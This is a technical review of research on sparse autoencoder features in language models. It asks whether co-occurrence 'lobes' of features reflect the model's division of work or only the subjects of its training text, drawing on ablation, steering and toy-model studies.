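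An L1 penalty encourages fragments even when more directions may be active. Take a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions. Rebuilding the point from those two directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. A third direction pointing at it needs a strength of 1, so adding that direction lowers the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the L1 loss and say that their results don't show that TopK training must produce fragments. The L1 proof also doesn't cover the Gemma Scope dictionary, whose loss penalises the number of active features.

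In practice, SAEs do split a single representation across several features. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 12 features that contributed most to the representation of months. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar split for temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. One SAE feature fires on cold weather and another on extreme heat, and each covers only part of a curve.

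Goodfire tries to reconstruct such curves by clustering SAE features based on statistical dependencies in when they fire, which is close to how Li and colleagues found the lobes. The method recovered several curved features, so a cluster of features that fire together may be one underlying feature that the SAE has split.

Fragments of a single feature could distort a lobe, even though a lobe with thousands of features is surely not a single curve. If a dictionary splits one feature into 12 fragments, they have 66 possible links among themselves, whereas the intact feature would have none. Subjects that the model represents with many-dimensional features would then get more entries in the dictionary and more weight in the graph.

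### Features whose meaning depends on the text

Some SAE features seem to mix unrelated things. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, including some at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. In one text, a pair of these layer 12 features distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

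The researchers tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one feature of a pair and asking a language model to judge which feature's examples the output resembled. For this pair, it judged 4 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 per cent when they came from other texts. Two further pairs at layer 12 gave similar results. The features have no fixed subject, and so no natural lobe, though they may have a consistent function, such as marking whichever topic is currently active.

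When the researchers removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE, it had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features aren't accidents of SAE training. They support the idea that SAE features reflect something in the model, but contradict the idea that each feature has one meaning.

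Most dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because a feature's strength can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Both members of a pair probably fire somewhere in most blocks of 256 tokens, so they count as firing together despite pointing in opposite directions. This would weaken the match between lobes and geometry.

### What happens when a phrase gets longer

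If each SAE feature stood for a separate property, adding a compatible property to a phrase, such as "yellow" to "shovel", should add features and leave the existing ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, each preceded by up to five adjectives in a sentence such as "This is a yellow shovel." They counted how many of the features that fired on the noun stopped firing when they added adjectives.

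Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's features disappeared, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. The researchers also ran each layer's SAE on the activations of earlier layers. For the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, so for many of them the information had been present and then faded or changed form. Most of these features had inputs close to zero on the noun, so they had dropped out without being strongly suppressed. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same losses.

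Bolik and colleagues also tested whether sets of active features match human categories better than the model's dense activations do. They took words from psychology experiments, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for the category "bird", and clustered them once by the Jaccard overlap between their active features and once by the cosine similarity of their dense activations. They scored both clusterings against the human categories using adjusted mutual information. The SAE features did no better, and in many settings their best score was below the best score from dense activations. Feature overlap also did not predict which members of a category people consider typical, with correlations near zero for most categories.

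This is a problem for the claim that SAE features are cleaner units, because here they offered no advantage over the vectors they came from. It is less of a problem for lobes, because Bolik and colleagues looked at features on a single noun, while a feature counts towards a lobe if it fires anywhere in 256 tokens. They also found that short passages of the Pile with overlapping features often shared a subject, such as political conferences. A set of features may therefore be unreliable for describing one word but still indicate quite well what a text is about.

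### Could the lobes survive anyway?

The best reply is that a lobe doesn't depend on any particular feature. If a new SAE replaced a third of the mathematics features with different ones that also fire in mathematics papers, the replacements would probably belong to the same lobe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than individual features.

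Gerasimov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that something like a cluster can recur even when its individual features don't. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. In an artificial example, features that shared a plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, even though the SAEs kept finding the plane. Different SAEs may therefore choose different directions within the same region. But in GPT-2 this region had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so it is a very loose group, and the analysis didn't use co-occurrence. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly reports that SAEs trained on different texts have different individual features but similar groups of features.

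*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested groups more directly, but they were groups of tokens, not features. It trained SAEs on the matrix that a Qwen model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and each SAE produced groups of related tokens. A third SAE recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens that two others had agreed on, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a simpler nearest-neighbour method. The complete groups still varied between runs, and counting only tokens that two SAEs already agree on inflates the third's recovery rate.

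Nobody appears to have published a test that repeats the lobe clustering with different seeds, widths and types of SAE. The features differ between dictionaries, so one can't compare their lobe labels directly. One could instead assign each held-out block of text to the most active lobe in each dictionary, then use AMI to measure how well the assignments agree. This would include features that have no counterpart in another dictionary, which matching features one by one would leave out.

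Gemma Scope already has seven widths for layer 12, so the width test needs no new SAEs. Researchers could also use it to check for the problem in the constructed example, by taking features that fire in both mathematics and prose in a narrow dictionary, finding their more specific versions in a wide one, and seeing whether those versions end up in different lobes. If they often did, and if links between lobes weakened as width grew, the dictionary would be creating some of the separation.

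The seed test does need new SAEs, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Agreement between those SAEs could be partly due to the shared seed. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) raises the same objection to another type of SAE, whose apparent stability came from runs that started with the same decoder weights. It recommends tracking whether dictionaries become more alike during training, as well as how alike they are at the end.

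Even if different dictionaries gave identical clusters, the subjects of the texts alone could still produce the lobes. A useful control would be to train SAEs on a copy of Gemma with random weights and cluster their features in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues did the training step with GPT-2 and found that few features of the random model were stable across seeds. But such features can still respond to particular tokens, and the commands in a mathematics paper tend to appear together whatever the model has learned. If the random model also had a code and mathematics lobe, the texts alone could explain it.

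## What happens when groups of features are switched off or amplified

To find out whether the features in a lobe work together, researchers have to change those features and measure what happens to the model's output. A control with random weights would not show this.

### Why firing together is not enough

In the constructed mathematics-and-prose model, features a1 and a2 fire in every mathematics text and never in prose. Suppose each has a strength of 1 when it fires, and the model gives a backslash a score of 2 in mathematics and 0 in prose. At least three different models would fit this description.

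| How the model computes the score | Score in mathematics | Change if a1 is off | Change if a2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × a1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 × a2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| a1 + a2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The phi coefficient between the two features is 1 in all three models, and the score is the same on every text. But both features contribute to the score only in the last model.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary text varies a model's activations along some directions but not along others, such as the difference between a1 and a2 in the example. Two models can give identical outputs on all the text and still respond differently to a push along a direction the text doesn't vary. No statistic computed from the activations and outputs on that text can therefore determine the effect of the push. This includes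 co-occurrence counts, which don't use the outputs.

In a large collection of text, most features sometimes fire without their usual partners, so real data rule out more possibilities than the example does. Guo and colleagues used sets of at most eleven comparable prompts, which leave almost every direction unexplored, but their experiments still show how badly association can predict effects. They switched off single features in four model-SAE pairs and tried to predict whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. A linear probe, fitted to how each feature's activation varied with the answer, got the sign right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity directly, got it right in 91 to 97 per cent. The probe can do worse than chance because it uses only the last token's activations, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only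 earlier in the prompt.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports much better agreement in models trained on gene activity in single cells. It compared a graph of causal effects between SAE features with a graph of their co-activation. Between 91 and 95 per cent of the features at the receiving end of the links were the same in both graphs. But the graphs had no features in common at the sending end, so they shared no links. The result shows that both methods pick out similar features at the receiving end, but it provides little evidence about whether features that fire together affect one another.

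### Groups for countries, words and verbs

The main experiment on groups in language models comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Li and colleagues found the lobes, with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features at each layer. Their prompts gave three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and then asked for a fourth. For each prompt, they found groups in four steps:

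1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
2. Link a feature to one in the next layer if the correlation between their strengths, across the tokens of the prompt, is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus, and any feature left without a link.
4. Treat each set of features that is still connected as a component.

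Links run only between neighbouring layers, so a component for China may be largely one piece of information that the residual stream carries forward, represented by a different SAE feature in each layer's dictionary. This differs from a lobe, whose features all belong to the same layer.

Deng and colleagues switched off each component in turn and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Usually only two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. The features in the other components had fired together just as reliably, but removing them had little effect on the answer, so firing together was not enough to give a group a role in the answer on these prompts. Those components might still matter for other outputs.

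The components that did matter had quite specific effects. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. Without the China component, its top answers were still capitals: Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. Without the component for capital cities, it gave much of the probability to "the", "China" and "Beijing".

Deng and colleagues next tried to replace one piece of information with another. They switched off the component for something in the prompt and amplified a component for something else by adding a fixed fraction of each feature's maximum activation. Replacing China with Nigeria in the question about capitals, for example, would succeed if the model answered "Abuja". They call the subject of a question its concept and the kind of answer requested its relation. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

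| Task | Concepts | Relations | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 10 countries | Capital, currency, language | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 11 English words | Spanish, French, German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 8 English verbs | Synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form, first letter | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The unmodified model answered every question correctly, so the new answers came from the intervention. The 90 per cent success rate for changing both parts of a country question is the best evidence for modular groups, because the country and the relation can be swapped at the same time. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results on this task, at 93, 97 and 92 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only countries, the task where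 the method works best overall.

### How much the groups contribute

Deng and colleagues selected the successful groups partly by hand, not by correlation alone. They first tried choosing components by the automatic descriptions of their features, but these were unreliable. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and some components for translation languages had descriptions about programming. For countries, they then chose the components whose removal changed the answer in the most sensible way. For translation and verbs, they combined several components that looked relevant and had a large effect. They think a simple algorithm could replace these manual choices, but the published success rates depend on them.

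The success rates also depend on the amplification strength. Changing the country worked 96 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.10, 54 per cent at 0.20 and 22 per cent at 0.25. Deng and colleagues report the rate at the best strength for each task, so those rates are best-case figures. They tested the components with a different prompt format from the one they had used to find them, which makes it less likely that the groups work only with one wording.

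For countries, intervening on a single feature produced most of the effect of intervening on a whole component. With only the feature whose removal had the largest effect, the success rates were 83 per cent for the concept, 83 per cent for the relation and 75 per cent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 per cent for whole components. Deng and colleagues conclude that many features represent each concept jointly. They may be right, but a component spread over many layers also changes the activations more than one feature does, which could partly explain the extra 10 to 15 percentage points. A comparison in which both interventions change the activations by the same amount would settle this.

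The researchers also checked whether switching off the components for one question made the answers to other questions worse. When testing questions from the same task, they excluded any that overlapped with the component.

| Components switched off | Accuracy on countries | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
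| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country and translation components are fairly specific, but removing the verb components also makes the model worse at the unrelated tasks of naming capitals and currencies.

The verb task also failed whenever the researchers changed the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense, and most failures produced unintelligible or irrelevant text. Tuning the strength separately for each relation raised the success rate for past tense to 3 per cent but left synonyms and antonyms at zero. Success also varied by verb, with only 6 per cent for "possess" and 20 per cent for "sink". When they changed "break" and "hide" to "sink" in past-tense questions, the model answered "sought" and "slid", so the "sink" component may have represented words beginning with s.

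Deng and colleagues suggest that a country component works by making particular words more likely, such as "Abuja" and "Naira". A component for antonyms can't work that way, because the right word is different for every verb. If so, the method would work only for groups that stand for particular content, not for those that carry out an operation.

### Features with the same job can have different effects

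One could test the link between firing and function by clustering features twice, once by when they fire and once by how they affect the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took the measurements needed for the second clustering, but they analysed each feature separately rather than clustering them. Their results suggest that clustering features by effect would be difficult.

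They used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the layer with the lobes. For each selected feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it, and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token. The direction of this change in context i is a vector **v**ᵢ of length 1. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between these directions over all pairs of the n contexts:

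$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

If C is near 1, removing the feature changes the output in the same way across contexts. If C is near 0, the effect varies across contexts or cancels out.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. They chose pointer-like features solely by how often they fired, keeping those active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and applying a similar requirement across different families of prompt. Any two features in such a group must therefore fire together on at least 80 per cent of the examples. They switched off each group at the last token of the prompt. The following results are for the TopK SAE, on examples that the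 model had answered correctly before the features were switched off.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing similar random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying what followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels given in the prompt | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules about made-up words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

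In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the chosen group did more damage than removing random features matched for number, frequency and average strength. This is the strongest support here for the idea that firing together indicates a shared role, because the researchers did not use the features' effects to choose them. It doesn't show that every feature in a group matters, since one or two could account for most of the damage. Some groups also overlap: for the TopK SAE, the groups for copying and for matching labels share 40 per cent of their combined features.

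The pointer-like features shared a role, but their effects on the output were not stable. Of the 239 selections of these features across the tasks and SAEs, 159 fitted none of the geometric patterns tested, 74 had effects scattered over many directions, and only three changed the output in one consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the score of a different word each time.

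The effects of value-like features were more regular, but rarely simple. Depending on the SAE, 14 to 36 per cent of those with enough contexts to analyse had effects confined to a few dimensions. Only 25 out of 10,632 had effects in one consistent direction.

So we may be able to tell from features firing in the same task that the group matters for that task, but not what each feature does to the output. Hoang and colleagues' results don't include a score for how well clusters based on effects would match clusters based on firing. Nobody seems to have repeated Lange and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of grouping on SAE features in a language model.

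### Do the effects add up?

Features can work together by contributing independently to the same output, so that their effects add up, or by depending on one another, so that removing one changes what another does. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much of a group's effect comes from features acting independently.

For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features at one token, removed random subsets of them, and measured a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They fitted a sum of separate effects to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. If g is the behaviour as a function of which features remain, the error of the best possible sum is

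$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\lVert g - \Pi_1 g \rVert^2}{V}$$

where Π₁g is that best sum and V is the variance of g over all subsets. A residual of 0.05 means that adding up separate effects explains 95 per cent of the variation.

One test compared the SAE features with rotated coordinates, which replace the 16 features' contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same total and span the same space. The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median residuals were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. This is some evidence that SAE features are closer to units the model uses than random mixtures are, though random mixtures are an easy baseline to beat.

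All 16 features fire on the same token, yet in many settings their effects are mostly additive, so firing together is poor evidence that features depend on one another. But a small residual can hide sizeable interactions. Suppose two features each raise a score by 1 alone and raise it by 3 together. The interaction is 1, as large as either feature's separate effect, but the residual is only about 0.05 because an additive model with an effect of 1.5 for each feature fits the four possible cases quite well.

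Interactions between features mattered more when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model. They used 16 steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. They did not divide the features into co-occurrence clusters, so it isn't known whether features interact more with others in their own cluster. This could be tested, and the test would measure dependence between features much more directly than phi does.

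### Why the small groups say little about lobes

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have switched off a whole lobe and measured the effect on mathematics, code and prose separately. Researchers still infer each lobe's role from the kinds of documents on which it is most active.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model using a method close to the one for finding lobes. They linked pairs of SAE features whose phi coefficient was above 0.35 and found four clusters of 27 to 64 features. The most active cluster indicated whether the car was meant to go straight, left or right in 98.3 per cent of scenes, but the model receives that instruction as an input, so the clusters partly recover information it was given. Steering single features changed the planned path and braking in predictable ways,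 but they did not steer whole clusters.

The successful groups in language models are also much easier to test than lobes. Deng and colleagues took components from prompts about a particular fact, kept the ones that changed the answer, and checked whether the model produced a particular word. A lobe contains thousands of features that nobody selected for their effects, and its supposed function, such as processing code, covers many different predictions.

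Lobes also include the frequent features that Deng and colleagues removed. In preliminary experiments, they found that switching off such features made the output incoherent, so switching off a whole lobe could break the model's general command of language. In one experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching off one cluster of features, grouped by their geometry, raised the loss by 5.65 nats per prediction, which is equivalent to making the correct token about 285 times less likely.

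### What a test of a lobe would need

To test whether the code lobe is specialised, researchers have to measure the loss on prose as well as on code after removing it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) made this kind of comparison for single neurons, including one that fires on French and one that fires on the programming language Go, by measuring how much removing each neuron raised the loss on different types of text. Removing a French neuron raised the loss on French by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

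The test also needs a control for the damage that removing any features would do. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets a suitable standard for features that are supposed to detect ungrammatical sentences. It compares removing those features with removing an equal number of random ones. Removing the supposed detectors must affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, which must stay nearly unchanged.

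For lobes, an equal number of random features isn't enough. Features in the code lobe fire more on code, so removing them changes the activations more on code than on prose. That alone could raise the loss more on code, even if the lobe had no special function. The control should therefore remove the same amount of activity on each type of text. A test on the existing layer-12 dictionary could go like this:

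1. Find the lobes using one set of documents, and keep a separate set for the test.
2. On each token, subtract the contributions of one lobe's features from the model's activation. Leave everything else in place, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the SAE's own errors don't add to the damage.
3. As a control, subtract a similar number of active features from all lobes, with a similar total strength on that token.
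4. Measure the increase in loss separately on code, mathematics, scientific prose and dialogue.
5. Repeat this for every lobe, with and without features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how three possible outcomes would look, as increases in loss in nats per token.

| Outcome | Code lobe off, loss on code | Code lobe off, loss on prose | Control, loss on code | Control, loss on prose |
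|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| More activity removed on code | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Functional specialisation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the second row, removing the lobe hurts code four times as much as prose, but removing the control does too, so it makes no difference whether the removed features belong to the lobe. Only the third row counts as specialisation. The case would be much stronger if removing a prose lobe hurt prose more than code, because code might be easier to disrupt.

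Mathematics and code need separate measurements because the lobe may respond to formal notation. Mathematics problems written in plain English would help test this. If removing the lobe made the model worse on source code and LaTeX formulas but not on the word problems, "notation lobe" would be a better name.

Passing this test would show that the lobe's features matter especially for code, but not that they work together, because thousands of features that each help with code independently would also pass. To test whether they work together, one could apply Ma and colleagues' method to features that are active on the same token, and check whether pairs from the same lobe interact more than equally common pairs from different lobes. One could also keep one lobe and switch off the rest, as in the sufficiency test that Golechha and colleagues used on clusters of neurons.

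A failed test would be harder to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) switched off GPT-2's features for particular names on prompts where the model had to supply the name. On average, this lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits and had almost no effect on other prompts. The features had a specific role, but the model didn't depend on them entirely because it had other pathways to the same answer. Gemma could similarly recover information about code from earlier tokens, or from the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. A small effect would therefore show that the lobe isn't necessary for code, but it could still normally contribute.

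## Why features that fire together lie close together

Li and colleagues found that features which fire together tend to point in similar directions, but they did not explain why. The best-known theory of how models arrange their features predicts nearly the opposite.

### What the toy models predict

If features are sparse and unrelated, the interference between overlapping directions is only noise, so a network performs best when the directions are as far apart as possible. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the directions spread out into regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

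Gemma also has room to keep its features nearly orthogonal. The dictionary used to study the lobes has 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If these were spread as evenly as possible, the cosine similarity between two of them would typically be about ±0.02, so they would interfere very little with each other.

Correlation between features doesn't obviously lead a network to place them close together. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network ten dimensions and two sets of ten features. The features in each set were active at the same times. The network made the features within each set perpendicular, so only features from different sets overlapped. This makes sense if interference is noise, because it does the most harm between features that are often active at once. By that logic, mathematics features should be perpendicular to one another and overlap with dialogue features, but in a lobe,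 mathematics features lie close to one another and apart from dialogue features. Toy networks put correlated features side by side only when they had too few dimensions to keep them perpendicular.

Jake Mendel had already argued that superposition can't explain where features lie, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Mendel imagines describing a model's activations to someone who has to build a working copy. You give them a list of features and their meanings, and explain that every activation is a sum of a few of these features. If superposition were a complete description, they could use any set of nearly perpendicular directions to represent the features.

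Mendel thinks this copy would be less useful to a model than the original, because the positions of the features carry information that the list leaves out. The main example is the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. Similar directions for the seven days wouldn't be surprising, but the days also lie on the circle in order, which superposition doesn't require. Including the decoder directions would fix the copy, but Mendel doesn't count this as an explanation, since nobody understands what all those numbers encode.

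Mendel also doubts that adding correlations between features to the description would be enough. Later work suggests that correlations explain more than Mendel expected, at least in simple networks, where they produce both clusters and ordered circles.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features of the earlier toy models with words from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and turned each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs into a bag of words, which is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that ignores word order. An entry is 1 if its word appears anywhere in the stretch.

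They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list into a much shorter one, with m numbers, and recover the original. This autoencoder stands in for the language model, not an SAE. Its middle layer is narrow, unlike an SAE's wide one, and the researchers know the true features in advance because the features are the words.

Each word i has a direction **w**ᵢ in the m-dimensional space. If fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate of it is

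$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from the other words present, and bᵢ is a learned offset. In the older toy models, a good network keeps the sum small and uses a negative offset to remove the rest. But if the other words tend to appear with word i, the sum is also evidence that word i is present, and the network can use it.

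Suppose four words always appear together. The network could give them perpendicular directions of length 1, so that each word supplies its own estimate of 1 and the four squared lengths add up to 4. Or it could give all four the same direction, each with a squared length of 1/4. Each word then supplies 1/4 of its own estimate and the other three supply 1/4 each, so the estimate is still 1. The squared lengths now add up to 1, and the words take up one dimension instead of four.

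The drawback is that if one of the four words occurs alone, the network estimates 1/4 for all of them. An offset of −1/4 would remove these false positives but would also lower the correct estimates from 1 to 3/4.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors shorter directions. Prieto and colleagues compare two ideal solutions for d features. If the network filters out all interference, every direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d. If it instead keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most, they add up to exactly m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. The second solution is accurate only if most of the variation in the data fits into m dimensions. Text comes fairly close to this because a few broad patterns account for much of which words appear together. Prieto and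 colleagues say that the earlier toy data with correlated pairs lacked such a small set of dominant patterns.

### Clusters and circles from word counts

With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters, such as sport, proper names and science. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the norm argument. The evidence comes from maps made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, so the gaps between clusters should be interpreted with the same caution as those on the lobe maps.

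The network relied on surrounding words to recover many words. It hardly recovered "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, and the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it. Even words that the network recovered badly lay in sensible clusters. A feature's position can therefore reflect what it usually occurs with, before the network has learned much about the feature itself.

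The months formed a circle because each month appears most often with its neighbours in the calendar. "Christmas" lay near December, so a mention of December raised the estimate for Christmas. A passage that mentioned all twelve months hardly raised that estimate, because the contributions of months on opposite sides of the circle cancelled out.

In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial months, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, as in the older toy models, and with 12 it gave every month its own perpendicular direction. The two theories therefore describe the same kind of network with different numbers of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full explanation of when each arrangement occurs.

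It isn't clear which side of this line Gemma falls on. The lobe dictionary has about seven features per dimension. The 800-dimensional network, where the clusters had already weakened, had 12.5 words per dimension. But Gemma may represent far more features than this dictionary contains, and developers usually train language models with weight decay.

A bigger difference is that the autoencoder puts all the words of a passage into one vector, while Gemma has a separate vector for each token. Features that are active 200 tokens apart in Gemma don't interfere with each other, even though the lobe study counts them as firing together. Constructive interference can therefore explain similar directions only for features that are active on the same token, unless the model keeps a record of the subject in each token's vector. The topic groups that Luo and colleagues found suggest that Gemma does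 this to some extent. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to list every word that had appeared so far. That task requires such a record, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to predict the next word.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, reach a similar conclusion from word embeddings. These are older models that give each word a single vector, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often i and j occur within the same short window, the embeddings are built from the quantity

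$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

The dot product of the vectors for words i and j equals Mᵢⱼ if the vectors have enough dimensions and M meets a technical condition. Mᵢⱼ is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −0.67 if half as often. Training therefore directly gives similar directions to words that occur together, without any division of labour inside the model.

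Karkada and colleagues prove that the months form a circle when the link between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They find the predicted shapes in both word embeddings and large language models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

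When Karkada and colleagues removed the counts for all pairs of months from a table of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 Wikipedia words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their positions could come from how often they occur with other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. If lobes form in the same way, two mathematics features could point in similar directions without ever firing together, because they fire with many of the same other features.

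### SAEs as topic models

The SAE itself may also favour features that follow the subjects of texts. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE's loss function from a topic model, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of themes. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each word of a document comes from one topic, and each topic has its own preferred words. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with small vectors and assume that a document's embedding, a single vector for the whole text, arises as follows:

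1. The document has a mixture of topics, such as 70 per cent cooking and 30 per cent travel.
2. The embedding is the sum of many contributions, each from one topic drawn from this mixture.
3. Each contribution has a random strength and points roughly in its topic's direction.
4. Some random noise is added at the end.

An SAE works backwards from the embedding to the topics. If D is the embedding, W holds the topic directions and **a** lists the strengths, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

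$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - W\mathbf{a} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how strongly small totals are favoured. This is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. The derivation needs three main assumptions:

- The contributions are extremely numerous and extremely small, but have a finite total.
- All contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction.
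- Given the document's mixture, the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another.

It also assumes that every mixture of topics is equally likely in advance. One step is not rigorous: the derivation uses an approximation that holds when a quantity called κ is large, but then sets κ to 1 to get the L1 penalty exactly. Other values of κ leave an extra term in the loss. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for TopK SAEs, but not for the JumpReLU type that Li and colleagues used.

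On this view, a single SAE feature is a narrow theme, and a lobe could be a very broad topic of the corpus. Girrbach and Akata build broad topics by merging an SAE's 3,072 features into between 50 and 500 groups. To test whether the groups made sense, they gave a language model five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for topics from the best rival method and 17 per cent for guessing. However, they grouped the features by the meanings of their associated words, not by which features fired together.

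The theory assumes that topics are independent, so it doesn't account for lobes. If every mixture of topics is equally likely, no two topics are more closely linked than any other two, and a graph of their co-occurrence has no clusters. This doesn't rule out the topic view, because an SAE can learn correlated features even if its loss function corresponds to a model without them. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that the assumption limits their derivation, and suggest relaxing it with hierarchical SAEs.

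Their theory could explain why features follow subjects, but not why those features lie close together, because it allows each topic's direction to be anything, even when topics are related. Explaining the closeness requires something like constructive interference. Also, a document embedding summarises a whole text, while the lobe dictionary reconstructs activations on single tokens, where themes may matter less.

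### The model's work or the text's subjects?

The lobes could reflect how Gemma divides its work, with one set of features processing code and another processing conversation. They could instead reflect which words and subjects occur together in the Pile, in which case any good representation of the same text would have them.

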